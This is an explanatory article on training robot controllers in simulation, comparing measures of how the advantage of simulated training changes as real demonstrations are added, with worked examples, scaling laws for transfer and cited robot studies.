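# Whether the advantage of simulator training in robot control fades with real-world experience

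## Training robot controllers in simulation

Sim-to-real training means teaching a robot's controller in a computer simulation, then running it on the physical machine. The idea is older than robot learning. argmin's *Reticulating Splines*, a set of lecture notes on control, traces it to Arthur Bryson, who in 1962 improved controllers by simulating a system, computing how sensitive the cost was to each control decision, and adjusting the decisions accordingly. Today nearly every company that builds humanoid robots teaches them to walk in simulation, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. The method is more contested for arms and hands.

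Simulated trials cost much less than real ones, so developers often train a robot controller in simulation first and add real trials as the robot starts working. It is unclear how much the simulated training still matters after thousands of real trials, or how far anyone should trust a safety test in the simulator by then. Both answers depend on how the training works.

### Policies, demonstrations and rewards

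Roboticists call the learned controller a policy. It is a function, now almost always a neural network, that takes in what the robot senses and outputs its next action, many times a second. The policy in *InsertAnything* (Ma, Meng and colleagues, 2026) pushes pegs into tight holes. Its inputs are the position of the fingertips relative to the hole, their velocity, the force on them in three dimensions, and the policy's previous action. It outputs a small shift and rotation of the gripper, which a conventional lower-level controller turns into motion.

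One way to train such a network is imitation learning, in which it copies recorded examples. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) describes a long-standing version. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control (teleoperation) while a computer logs the camera images and joint states. The training program then gives the network one moment from the log, has it predict the next action, and adjusts its parameters to reduce the difference between the prediction and what the operator did.

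Reinforcement learning needs no operator. The robot tries things, a scoring rule attaches a reward to each step, and the algorithm makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. The quantity it tries to maximize is the expected discounted return,

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Often a second network learns to estimate the return still to come from a given state, which is the state's value, and the algorithm uses those estimates to judge which actions helped. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, got by with fewer than ten reward terms for walking. The robot earns points for matching the commanded speed and turning rate and for every step without a fall, and loses points for jerky commands,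 a leaning torso or crossed feet.

Rewards are harder to write for tasks that involve tools. Understanding AI recounts a 2017 attempt to teach a simulated robot to hammer a nail. Training failed when the robot was rewarded only for finishing the job, because a robot that moves at random almost never drives a nail, so there is nothing to reinforce. When it was rewarded for intermediate steps, it learned the task after 50 hours of training, though with an awkward grip. With 25 human demonstrations, it learned in about six hours.

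### What a simulator computes and where it errs

A physics simulator repeats two computations. It first calculates the forces and contacts from the policy's command and the current state of the robot and its surroundings, and steps the equations of motion forward by a small fraction of a second. It then calculates what the sensors would register in the new state, including camera images. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey, writes the first as a transition model $T_s(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, the probability of the next state given the current state and action, and the second as an observation model $O_s(z_t \mid s_t)$. Each model approximates a real counterpart that nobody can write down exactly.

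Simulation is attractive in large part because it is fast. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026), a project on four-legged robots, ran 4,096 simulated environments at once on a single graphics card. Seo and colleagues trained a humanoid to walk in 15 minutes on one card. A simulated fall does not damage any hardware, and a program can instantly return a dropped part to its exact starting position, whereas in a laboratory a person has to do it. Simulation also provides quantities that the robot's sensors do not measure. Ma and colleagues gave friction coefficients to the value network during training but not to the policy, which would not have them on the real robot.

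The other reason is that real robot data is scarce. The developers of GPT-3 could train it on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of existing text, but Potter notes that no comparable public stock exists for robots. Each hour of teleoperation occupies a robot and a person, the operator often can't feel what the robot touches, and, as he understands it, only a fraction of the recordings end up useful. Understanding AI reported in 2026 that the largest open dataset of robots performing tasks, ABC-130K, holds 3,500 hours. For a single project, *MolmoB0T* (2026), researchers at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) programmatically generated 5,704 hours of simulated data.

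All of that data carries the simulator's errors, and the worst are probably in how it models contact. Real materials give under pressure, friction changes with speed, and two surfaces can stick, slip and separate within moments. To keep the computation fast, simulators replace this with point contacts, simplified friction laws or stiff springs. Aljalbout and colleagues say these simplifications produce spurious forces, unstable grasps and motions that no real object would make. In contact-rich tasks, according to *ConCent* (2026), subtle differences in contact dynamics can change the outcome entirely, as when a peg catches on the rim of a hole instead of sliding in.

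Most simulators also oversimplify motors, which deliver torque instantly and in proportion to the command, whereas real ones lag, have play in their gears, and weaken as the battery voltage drops. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* reports serious trouble moving its walking policy to the robot until a neural network that models the motors was added. Simulators handle soft objects even less well. In the comparison in *SimWeaver* (2026), cloth in one widely used simulator became unstable and the robot failed to grasp the garment, while in another the cloth passed through rigid parts. The comparison served to introduce a rival simulator, but these kinds of failure are familiar. Rendered camera images also often lack lens flare, colour fringing and the distortion that a rolling shutter adds to moving scenes.

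A policy under training can also exploit such errors. If a flaw in the simulated physics makes some odd grip work, reinforcement learning will tend to find that grip, and the simulated score will rise for a reason that doesn't exist on the robot. According to argmin, no one knows how accurate a simulator has to be. Adding detail doesn't always help. The notes cite an autonomous-driving study in which a crude model of the car's motion worked as well as a more accurate one. A model "needs to be perfect in exactly the right places", and usually nobody can tell in advance which places those are.

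### Three routes to the physical robot

The most direct route is zero-shot transfer, in which developers run the network on the robot without training it on any real data. To make the policy tolerate the simulator's errors, they use domain randomization, which varies the simulator during training. Each simulated episode uses new values for properties such as friction, mass and motor delay, and the policy has to do well across the whole range. If the real robot falls within that range, its exact values shouldn't matter much. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* used foot friction coefficients between 0.4 and 1.1. Seo and colleagues also shoved the simulated robot every five to ten seconds. Where the policy works from camera images, as in *MolmoB0T*, the program also varies lights, surface textures and camera positions. Wide variation slows learning, and the ranges are partly guesswork. argmin asks what the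 right distribution of friction coefficients would even be.

Fine-tuning takes a network trained in simulation and keeps training it on real data, which may be demonstrations or the robot's own trials. It is easily confused with another common practice, in which engineers watch the robot fail, correct the simulator and train the network in it again. In that case, the real trials affect the network only through the corrections to the simulator.

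In co-training, a single policy learns from simulated and real data at the same time. The main setting is the simulated share, the probability that a training sample comes from the simulator. A share of 1 is zero-shot transfer, and a share of 0 is training on real data alone. The share can be set independently of the number of recordings, so a team with 180 simulated demonstrations and 60 real ones can draw half its samples from each.

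Reported gains from mixing simulated and real data are often large. *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (2025) found that adding simulated data improved real performance by 38% on average across a robot arm and a humanoid. In *HyperSim* (2026), adding only 35 human demonstrations to simulated data raised the success of one type of policy by over 35%. In *DEXTERA* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), mixing raised real success with multi-fingered hands from 29.2% to 61.9%. When the team took motions that had succeeded in simulation and replayed them on the robot, about 88% succeeded there too. This suggests that crude physics may have hurt the simulation-only policies less than differences between simulated and real visual input.

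Combining real and simulated demonstrations doesn't always improve on simulation alone. On one humanoid task in *Zero-HLM* (2026), a policy trained on 100 real and 800 simulated demonstrations succeeded in 11 of 20 trials and did worse than a policy trained only on simulated data. The paper's tentative explanation is that the simulated and real images still looked too different to combine well.

### Walking and handling objects

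Zero-shot transfer has its best record in walking. In *HuMBLE*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained a walking policy in simulation and ran it on Boston Dynamics' Atlas humanoid, giving the simulated and real robots the same commands. At a commanded speed of 1.2 metres per second, the simulated robot settled within 0.03 m/s of the target and the real one within 0.06 m/s. At 2 m/s, the errors were 0.13 and 0.20 m/s. For most commands, the two robots' errors differed by no more than 0.05 m/s in speed and 0.10 radians per second in turning, though the difference grew somewhat in the fastest turns.

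Simulator training has also worked for rougher motions. In *ZEST*, Sleiman, Li and colleagues (2026) had Atlas crawl on its belly and breakdance using policies trained without any real robot data. Each policy took about ten hours to train on one graphics card. These motions involve a lot of contact, with the forearms and back as well as the feet. However, both teams included engineers from the company that makes Atlas, and presumably had a better model of its joints and motors than most laboratories could build.

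Handling objects involves things the robot's makers did not design. In *SARI*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained an arm to switch on a lamp by pressing it, with the lamp in one of six places. The policy with only simulated demonstrations reached the lamp in all 60 trials but never switched it on. A policy with 60 real demonstrations, recorded at two of the six places, completed half its trials at those two. In *Play2Perfect*, Lum, Kedia and colleagues (2026) found a more gradual decline with a five-fingered hand that inserts a peg. Without any real-world training, it succeeded 10 times out of 10 with 10 mm of clearance, 9 times with 2 mm and 6 times with 0.5 mm. In simulation, the same method succeeded 92% of the time at 1 mm and 80% at 0.2 mm. Most of the real failures came during the final contact.

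The pattern has exceptions. Ma and colleagues trained one insertion policy entirely in simulation, on a hexagonal peg, and it succeeded in 95% of trials across eight real insertion tasks it had not been trained on. But the gripper already held the part at the start, a person had calibrated the position of the hole by guiding the robot to it, and the policy could use force sensors to guide the insertion. Without those aids, the task is much closer to the one Lum's team struggled with.

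Large amounts of varied simulated data may also produce a capable policy when the physics is easy. In *MolmoB0T*, a policy trained without real robot data succeeded in 79.2% of real pick-and-place trials, compared with 39.2% for π0.5, a leading policy trained on more than 10,000 hours of real data. The two networks also differ in design, so the gap can't be attributed to data alone. When the team trained a network with the design of π0.5's predecessor on the same simulated data as the first policy, it reached 46.5%. The project did not cover tasks involving insertion, cloth or rope. Most of the experts Understanding AI interviewed doubted that simulation could do for manipulation what it has done for walking.

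### Three quantities that can move separately

The lamp, peg and walking Atlas results are evidence about different things. The simulation advantage is how much better a policy performs on the real robot with simulated training than without it, given the same amount of real data. At the two lamp positions with real demonstrations, co-training succeeded in 11 of 20 trials (55%) and real data alone in 10 of 20 (50%), a negligible advantage.

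The sim-to-real gap is a policy's score in the simulator minus its score on the robot. Aljalbout and colleagues call this the performance gap, ignore its sign, and distinguish it from the reality gap, the mismatch between the two environments. The sign is worth keeping because it shows whether the simulator overstates or understates a policy's performance. π0.5 averaged 10% in Ai2's simulated tests and 39.2% on the real robot, so the simulator evidently understated its performance, although the two sets of tasks were not identical.

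Predictive validity is how well simulated scores predict real ones, or at least rank policies in the right order. A simulator can rank policies well even if its scores are far from the real ones. *FabricBench* (2026) tested one policy on six cloth tasks, first in simulation and then on a two-armed robot. The order of difficulty was nearly the same in both, with a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement. However, the test covered only six tasks, and it ranked tasks for a single policy, whereas a developer choosing between updates needs to rank policies on the same task.

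A hypothetical robot arm packs bottles into crates. After 50 real demonstrations, it succeeds 70% of the time with simulated training and 40% without. After 5,000, the rates are 94% and 93%, so the advantage has shrunk from 30 points to one. The engineers also test each proposed update in the simulator. Three candidates score 60%, 70% and 80% there, then pack 74%, 84% and 94% of real crates. Because the simulator's score is 14 points too low each time, the engineers can still use it to pick the best candidate, and they can forecast that candidate's real score by adding 14 points.

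Suppose a four-legged robot inspects a refinery. Its real trials are nearly all routine patrols, which teach it little about recovering from a stumble, so simulated training adds 25 points to its score in the first month and still adds 25 in the twelfth. In the first month, three candidate policies score 60%, 70% and 80% in the simulator and 45%, 55% and 65% on site. By the twelfth month, the leg joints have worn and oil has made the floor slick, but the simulator includes neither change. Three new candidates score 95%, 96% and 97% in simulation and 85%, 81% and 77% on site. The average gap is still 15 points, but the candidate with the highest score in simulation now has the lowest score on site.

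## Measuring whether the advantage fades

In the bottle-packing example, the advantage of simulated training falls from 30 points to one as the number of real demonstrations grows from 50 to 5,000. Suppose an arm without simulated training needs 300 real demonstrations to reach 70%, which the arm with simulated training reaches after 50, and 7,000 to reach 94%, which the other reaches after 5,000. Simulated training then saves the team 250 demonstrations at the start and 2,000 at the end. The benefit has nearly gone if it is measured in points, but it has grown eightfold if it is measured in demonstrations saved.

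### Points, demonstrations and final level

Imagine a graph with the number of real demonstrations along the bottom and the failure rate up the side. One curve, $e_0(n)$, gives the failure rate after $n$ real demonstrations without simulated training, and the other, $e_s(n)$, gives it with simulated training. Three measures compare them:

$$V(n) = e_0(n) - e_s(n), \qquad e_0\big(n + H(n)\big) = e_s(n), \qquad F = \lim_{n\to\infty} V(n).$$

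The vertical measure $V$ is the simulation advantage, in percentage points. The horizontal measure $H$ is the real-data saving, the number of extra real demonstrations the policy without simulated training would need to catch up. The final-level measure $F$ is the difference that remains when additional real data no longer helps either policy.

Some published results on pretraining show both how much it raises success with the same amount of data and how much data it saves. *Latent Action Pretraining Through World Modeling* (2025) describes a policy pretrained on videos of people and then fine-tuned on a simulated benchmark. With 50 demonstrations it succeeded 88.0% of the time, 17.5 points more than a different policy without that pretraining, which reached 70.5%. With 20 demonstrations it reached 77.0%, so it saved more than 30 demonstrations at that level of success. In *FlowScope* (2026),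 a surgical robot policy pretrained on how points in a scene move picked up a needle in 52% of trials with half the demonstrations, against 28% for a policy trained from scratch. It took all the demonstrations for the from-scratch policy to reach 54%, so pretraining helped about as much as doubling the data. *Physical AI* (2026), a review, gives the saving as a ratio. It cites a Toyota Research Institute study in which fine-tuned policies matched single-task training with three to five times less task data.

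The number of real demonstrations that simulated training saves is harder to measure than its advantage in success rate, because someone has to keep collecting real data for the policy without simulated training until it catches up. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, had an arm move a chess king and counted successes in 25 trials. With 32 real demonstrations, the policy with simulated pretraining succeeded 7 times and the policy without it 0 times. The counts were 18 and 2 with 128 demonstrations, and 14 to 17 and 5 to 10 with 256. The gap in successes therefore grew and then shrank. At 128 demonstrations, simulated pretraining saved more than 128 additional ones, since the policy without it did worse even with 256, but the experiment can't show how many more.

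### A head start of 100 demonstrations

A small calculation shows how far the measures can diverge. Let the failure rate without simulation be $n^{-0.5}$, so that four times the data halves it, and let simulated training be worth exactly 100 real demonstrations:

$$e_0(n) = n^{-0.5}, \qquad e_s(n) = (n+100)^{-0.5}.$$

With 10 real demonstrations, the failure rate is 0.316 without simulator training and 0.095 with it. With 100, the rates are 0.100 and 0.071, and with 1,000 they are 0.0316 and 0.0302. The advantage shrinks from 22 percentage points to 0.15, a factor of 150, but simulator training saves 100 real demonstrations in every case. That saving is ten times the number of real demonstrations used in the first case and a tenth of the number used in the last.

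The advantage shrinks because the curve flattens, not because the simulated training has changed. An extra 100 demonstrations help a policy less when it already has 1,000. For large $n$ the advantage is roughly $50\,n^{-1.5}$, so each tenfold increase in real data cuts it by a factor of about 32. It would shrink in the same way if the team had started with 100 extra real demonstrations instead. A shrinking vertical advantage is therefore weak evidence of a problem with the simulator.

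### Four curves

Simulated training could also act as a constant multiplier rather than a fixed head start, making every real demonstration count for more, for example by improving the policy's visual perception. If each demonstration counts as four, the failure rate is $e_s(n) = (4n)^{-0.5}$, which is half the rate without simulation at any $n$.

Simulated training could also raise the final level of performance. Perhaps the real demonstrations never include a dropped bottle, so a policy trained on them alone can't get below 5% failures. If the simulator includes enough drops to lower that limit to 2%, then $e_0(n) = 0.05 + n^{-0.5}$ and $e_s(n) = 0.02 + n^{-0.5}$.

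Finally, simulator training could eventually do harm. Suppose it is again worth 100 demonstrations, but also introduces a flaw that real data never removes and that adds three percentage points to the policy's error. The error is then $e_s(n) = 0.03 + (n+100)^{-0.5}$, compared with $e_0(n) = n^{-0.5}$ without simulator training.

| Curve | Advantage in points at 10, 100 and 1,000 real demonstrations | Real demonstrations saved at the same sizes |
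|---|---|---|
| Fixed head start | 22.1; 2.9; 0.15 | 100; 100; 100 |
| Constant multiplier | 15.8; 5.0; 1.6 | 30; 300; 3,000 |
| Higher final level | 3.0; 3.0; 3.0 | 2; 104; about 379,000 |
| Eventual harm | 19.1; −0.1; −2.9 | 54; −1; −724 |

At 10 demonstrations, the head start, the multiplier and the harmful case all show an advantage of 16 to 22 points, and few robot experiments could tell them apart. The differences become clear only with much more real data. The ratio of the two failure rates helps distinguish the constant multiplier, where it stays at 2, from the fixed head start, where it falls towards 1 (from 3.3 at 10 demonstrations to 1.05 at 1,000). Simulator training has raised the final level if the policy without it stops improving, however much real data it gets, while the other is still ahead. In this example, once the simulator-trained policy has had about 1,100 demonstrations,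 no amount of real data alone would match it, so the saving in real data becomes infinite. If simulator training eventually does harm, the curves cross and the simulator-trained policy falls behind.

A pretrained policy may start ahead of one without robot pretraining and end behind it even if pretraining did no harm. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026) compares π0.5, which was pretrained on data from many robots, with ACT, a smaller network with no robot pretraining. The task was to put a ball in a basket with a low-cost arm. With 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200 demonstrations, π0.5 succeeded in 16, 28, 27, 30 and 29 of 40 trials, and ACT in 1, 11, 18, 37 and 35. Cowling trained each network for the same number of steps at every data size, so π0.5 saw each recorded frame about 31 times when it had 12 demonstrations and about twice when it had 200. Its plateau may only mean that training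 stopped too early. The two networks also differ in design, and Cowling tested them on different days in different light. Cowling concludes only that pretraining gave a large advantage at 12 and 25 demonstrations and no measurable one at 100 or 200.

To separate the four curves properly, a team would train the same network with and without simulated data at several widely spaced amounts of real data, continuing each run until further steps no longer help.

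### Scaling laws for transfer

The shape of the curve is easier to study in language models, where data is plentiful and tests are cheap. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained networks of many sizes to predict Python code. Some learned only from Python, and others learned from ordinary text first. The team then took the horizontal measure: how many extra characters of Python would a network of the same size have needed, without pretraining, to predict Python equally well? They called the answer the effective data transferred, $D_T$, and found that it followed a power law,

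$$D_T = k\,(D_F)^{\alpha}\,N^{\beta},$$

where $D_F$ is the amount of Python used in fine-tuning, in characters, and $N$ is the number of parameters in the network. For pretraining on text, the fitted constants were $k = 1.9\times10^4$, $\alpha = 0.18$ and $\beta = 0.38$.

The exponent $\alpha$ determines how the saving changes with real data. If it were 0, pretraining would be a fixed head start, and if it were 1, a constant multiplier. At 0.18 it is much closer to a head start. Ten times as much Python raises the effective data transferred by a factor of only 1.5, so the total saving grows, but the saving per character of Python falls by a factor of 6.6. For a network of 40 million parameters fine-tuned on 300,000 characters, the formula gives a transfer of 142 million characters, about 475 times the fine-tuning data. With 3 million characters it gives 215 million, or 72 times. In the paper's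 plot for that network, the first ratio is nearer 1,000, so the formula seems accurate to within about a factor of two.

Pretraining on a mixture of text and code in other programming languages, which is closer to the target, raised $k$ about elevenfold but lowered $\alpha$ to 0.096. The mixture transferred more data at every size in the study, but the amount transferred grew even more slowly as Python data was added. If robots behaved similarly, a better simulator would save more real trials, but the ratio of trials saved to trials run would fall slightly faster as real data accumulated. This is speculative, since Hernandez and colleagues studied one target and one type of network, and said they didn't know whether the law would hold for reinforcement learning.

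Work on images in the same year led to a different curve. Mikami, Fukumizu and colleagues (2021), in *A Scaling Law for Syn2Real Transfer*, pretrained networks on computer-generated images and fine-tuned them on real photographs, which is a closer analogy to simulator training. They proposed a formula that Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, later fitted to a language model in this form:

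$$L(p,f) = (A\,p^{-\alpha} + G)\,f^{-\beta} + E.$$

Here $L$ is the error, $p$ the amount of pretraining, $f$ the amount of fine-tuning data, and $E$ the error that no training can remove. $G$, the transfer gap, limits how much even unlimited pretraining can help. Pretraining affects only the term in brackets, so it cuts the removable error by the same proportion at every $f$. Solving for the extra data that would have the same effect gives

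$$\frac{f_2}{f_1} = \left(\frac{A+G}{A\,p^{-\alpha}+G}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

where $f_2$ is the fine-tuning data that an unpretrained network needs to match a pretrained one with $f_1$. The right-hand side doesn't contain $f_1$, so this is the constant multiplier.

Barnett fitted the formula to five datasets, including mathematics papers, company emails and the genome of a house cat, and none of the alternatives tested did substantially better. The transfer gap ranged from 0.17 for the mathematics papers to 2.57 for a fictional encyclopedia. But the fine-tuning sets had only 10 to 1,100 data points, and over that range a slowly falling multiplier might easily look constant. The 2021 power law also has a limited range, fitting only while the fine-tuning data is at most a tenth of what the network would need to come within 1% of its best performance.

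Later theory suggests that the answer depends partly on how models are trained. In *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning* (2026), fine-tuned language models could improve faster with data than models trained from scratch if the pretraining data also grew, but this lead shrank with longer training on the target. Robot results are still too imprecise to distinguish between the laws. As *Physical AI* points out, each real success rate comes from tens or hundreds of trials, which leaves any fitted exponent uncertain.

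### Ossification

Neither law accounts for pretraining that hurts performance, but Hernandez and colleagues found cases of it. Their smallest networks, with about a million parameters, did better when trained from scratch than after pretraining once they had more than about 100 million characters of Python. Small pretrained networks failed to catch up even with 10 or 100 times the data that should have been enough for their size. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification and suggest that pretraining can leave a network's weights in a state from which they no longer adapt well. They did little tuning in this range and warned that a better training recipe might remove the effect, or that large networks might not show it.

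In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) tested whether repeated passages in pretraining data can cause ossification. They found that they can, but the effect was large only when 90% of the pretraining data was text repeated at the most damaging frequency. In that case, the fine-tuned network performed like one 1.6 times smaller trained from scratch.

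*ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) also reports a crossing, in larger models. The study trained two-billion-parameter models on one language each, starting either from scratch or from a model already trained on many languages. The multilingual start was ahead at first, but training from scratch overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. The paper does not explain why. For Hindi and Swahili, those tokens included many repeats of the same text, so the counts measure the amount of training, not necessarily the amount of new data.

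Mikami and colleagues give a reason to expect harm when engineers freeze part of the network during fine-tuning, as they often do with large models. They assume in their formula that fine-tuning can change the whole network, in which case the errors from pretraining and fine-tuning multiply. If part of the network is frozen, the errors add instead, and no amount of real data can remove what the frozen part got wrong, which would produce the eventual-harm curve.

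Ossification appears when target data is abundant. Robot teams that fine-tune a network of several billion parameters on a few hundred demonstrations probably have far too little data to see it, though a fleet that records every working day might collect enough. Ossification differs from the sudden unlearning that can occur when reinforcement learning restarts on a real robot, because that unlearning happens early and with little real data.

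### Ceilings and small samples

A test that is too easy can hide an advantage. *ZERITH V2.5* (2026) reports results for a policy at several stages of pretraining on robot data. Each version received the same further training and was then tested on two simulated benchmarks. Scores ranged from 98.10% to 98.95% on the standard benchmark, LIBERO, and from 79.24% to 93.70% on LIBERO-Plus, which adds disturbances to the tasks. Without robot pretraining, the scores were 94.70% and 57.21%. Robot pretraining therefore added about four points on LIBERO and as many as 36 on LIBERO-Plus.

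When success rates are close to 100%, it helps to compare failure rates. Raising success from 99.0% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point but cuts failures to a tenth, which matters a great deal to people near the robot. However, measuring a low failure rate takes many trials.

A policy that succeeds in 20 out of 20 trials could still have a failure rate as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of 20 straight successes is $(1-p)^{20}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.14. With no failures in $n$ trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly $3/n$, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure.

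For scores in between, many researchers use the Wilson interval. With $k$ successes in $n$ trials, $\hat p = k/n$ and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, its two ends are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

According to *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), 5 successes in ten trials are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 24% to 76%, and 10 successes with any rate above 72%. In an example from *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), one pancake-making policy succeeded in 15 of 18 trials (83%) and another in 11 of 17 (65%), but their Wilson intervals overlap, running from 61% to 94% and from 41% to 83%.

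For safety claims, *CORE-RL* (2026) favors the Clopper–Pearson interval, which contains the true rate at least 95% of the time for any number of trials but is wider as a result. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) argues that this interval can require more trials than necessary and recommends tighter bounds. Both methods assume independent trials drawn from the conditions the policy will face. Repeated tests on ten fixed object positions don't meet that assumption, and their scores are still noisy. When Cowling ran the same policy twice on the same ten positions, the two scores differed by 2 successes on average. Two such scores had to differ by about 6 successes before chance was an unlikely explanation.

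The simulation advantage is the difference between two of these uncertain rates, and the number of trials needed to detect it rises steeply as it shrinks. In the head-start example with 10 real demonstrations, about 50 trials of each policy give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. With 1,000 demonstrations, an 80% chance requires more than 200,000 trials of each. A laboratory that runs 50 trials of each policy at every data size will probably detect the advantage at 10 demonstrations and almost certainly miss it at 1,000, even though the simulated training still helps as much as 100 extra real demonstrations would.

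## What happens when real demonstrations are added

Telling the four curves apart requires comparisons at several amounts of real data. *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining Of Diffusion Policies For Planar Pushing* (Wei, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports comparisons at three amounts for a single task, in which a robot arm views a table through two cameras and pushes a T-shaped block into a marked position. A person recorded 10, 50 or 150 real demonstrations by remote control, and a planning program generated 500 or 2,000 simulated ones.

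### A gain that disappeared at 150 demonstrations

With real data alone, the policy succeeded in 2 of 20 trials after 10 demonstrations, 10 after 50, and all 20 after 150. Co-training, which adds simulated data, raised the score to 14 with 10 demonstrations and 18 with 50, according to the project's web page, *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining for Diffusion Policies* (Wei, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025). (One version of the paper, which covers fewer trials, gives 19 instead of 18.) With 150 demonstrations, the scores fell slightly under co-training, within the margin of error. The simulation advantage therefore shrank from 60 percentage points to 40, and then to about zero.

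The simulated data may have replaced about as many real demonstrations when there were 50 of them as when there were 10. With 10 real demonstrations, the co-trained policy did better than the real-only policy with 50 and worse than the one with 150, so the simulated data replaced somewhere between 40 and 140 demonstrations. With 50, the same reasoning gives a range of 0 to 100. A fixed number between 40 and 100 fits both results. A constant multiplier on the number of real demonstrations fits less well, since it would have to be at least 5 with 10 demonstrations and at most 3 with 50. But 18 and 20 successes out of 20 are too close to tell apart, so these trials can't rule out a constant multiplier.

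The advantage at 10 and 50 real demonstrations is probably somewhat inflated. For each amount of real data, the team trained only one real-only policy but eight co-trained policies, which differed in their share of simulated data and number of simulated demonstrations. The best of eight noisy scores tends to overstate how good that policy is. However, every co-trained policy beat the real-only one at both 10 and 50, so picking the best score can't explain the whole difference.

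The zero gain at 150 demonstrations is also doubtful, because a policy that succeeds 20 times out of 20 leaves no room for improvement. Wei and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second simulator in place of the real world, with physics and lighting different from the first. People supplied its demonstrations by remote control, as on the real robot. The team could run up to 200 trials of each policy in this simulator, and co-training still helped at 150 demonstrations, though at 10 and 50 it helped less than on the real robot. So the advantage on the real robot at 150 may have shrunk to a few percentage points, too little for 20 trials to detect.

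### A gain that rose first

In the chess experiment by Kripner and Straka, the advantage of simulator training grew from 28 percentage points with 32 real demonstrations to 64 points with 128 demonstrations. With 256 demonstrations, it shrank to between 16 and 48 points, depending on the length of training. None of the four curves rises before it falls.

The likely reason is that a success rate can't go below zero. A trial succeeds only if the arm finds the right square, grips the king, carries it and sets it down, so a policy can improve for some time without completing a single move. Moves are also hard to complete because the arm is a cheap 3D-printed model whose links bend by up to 2 cm under load, and a grip a few millimetres off centre topples the king. With 32 demonstrations, the policy without simulated pretraining never gripped the king, and the one with it failed in most trials.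 The pretrained policy had learned a good deal from the simulated moves, but it still needed real data to complete moves reliably.

The evidence for the rise is stronger than the evidence for the fall. With 25 trials per policy, the increase from 28 to 64 points is about 2.6 times its standard error. The later decrease is between one and three times its standard error, depending on which of the policies with 256 demonstrations is used in the comparison, so it could be partly due to chance.

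The policy with simulated pretraining and 32 real demonstrations did about as well as the policies with 256 real demonstrations and no simulation (7 successes against 5 to 10). It needed roughly 220 fewer demonstrations, or one-eighth as many, though each setting had only one training run.

Kripner and Straka also ran a larger study in the simulator, with 1,000 trials per policy. It shows how easily training choices can distort such comparisons. One policy, trained on 10,000 simulated demonstrations, succeeded in 29% of trials near the end of training and in 60% after a final phase in which the learning rate fell to zero. No policy succeeded at all with fewer than about 4,000 training updates, however many demonstrations it had. Training one policy longer than another, or giving only one of them a final phase of falling learning rate, can therefore produce a gap as large as the simulation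 advantage in most of the real experiments.

### Where the advantage lasted

*Sim-and-Real Co-Training* tested the widest range of real dataset sizes on a physical robot. A humanoid had to move objects between four pairs of containers, such as from a cutting board to a basket. The study combined 4,000 simulated demonstrations with 40 to 400 real ones. The policy trained on both outperformed the policy trained only on real demonstrations at every size, including 400. With 200 real demonstrations, the scores were 70.8% and 30.6%, respectively.

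These scores come from 36 trials per policy, with half credit for picking up an object without placing it. The test objects (a can, a lemon and a cucumber) were not in the real demonstrations, which probably partly explains why the advantage lasted. In a separate test with new objects and cups of other colours, a policy trained on 20 real demonstrations of a single red cup scored 10%, while a co-trained policy scored 80%. More recordings of the same few objects might not close a gap like this.

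In other tasks from the same project, the advantage of simulated data did shrink as real demonstrations were added. With 50 real demonstrations of closing a cabinet door, an arm succeeded in one of ten trials without simulated data and in all ten with it. With 100, the real-only policy reached 80%, which leaves at most 20 points for simulation to add. For moving a cup, the team tested between 1 and 50 real demonstrations and concluded that simulated data "plays a minor role" once there are enough of them. So 50 demonstrations left little for simulation to add with a cup, but 400 were too few to do the same with four pairs of containers and unfamiliar objects. How much of the task the real demonstrations cover seems to matter more than how many there are.

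In a harder two-handed task, a humanoid passed a Rubik's cube from one hand to the other by setting it on the table. It succeeded 15% of the time when trained on 50 real demonstrations and 30% when trained on 100. With 50 real and 1,000 simulated demonstrations, it succeeded 50% of the time. Adding the simulated demonstrations therefore helped more than adding 50 real ones, and the policy trained only on real data still had much room to improve.

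Yan, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Variable-Friction In-Hand Manipulation for Arbitrary Objects via Diffusion-Based Imitation Learning*, found that simulated data still gave an advantage after more real data had stopped helping. Their robot hand has two fingers whose surfaces switch between slippery and grippy, so it can slide or roll an object to a new position without letting go. A trial succeeds if the object ends within 5 mm and about 6 degrees of its target. The team trained the policy on the same 10,000 simulated recordings plus up to 300 real ones of a single object, part cube and part cylinder. The policy succeeded in 33.3% of trials with no real recordings, about 70% with 100, and 93.3% with 200, after which success levelled off. With 200 real recordings and no simulated ones, it succeeded in 73.3%.

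If the real-only policy has levelled off at 73.3%, simulated training has raised the final level of performance, but two data sizes are weak evidence of levelling off. Each score also comes from only 30 trials, with 28 successes for co-training and 22 for real data alone. By an exact test, a difference that large would arise by chance 8% of the time. Across five objects, with 100 real recordings each, co-training averaged 71.3% and real data alone 54.0%. The advantage was 17 points at 100 recordings and 20 at 200, though the first figure is an average over objects and the second is for one object. For an object made of three cylinders, co-training did not help.

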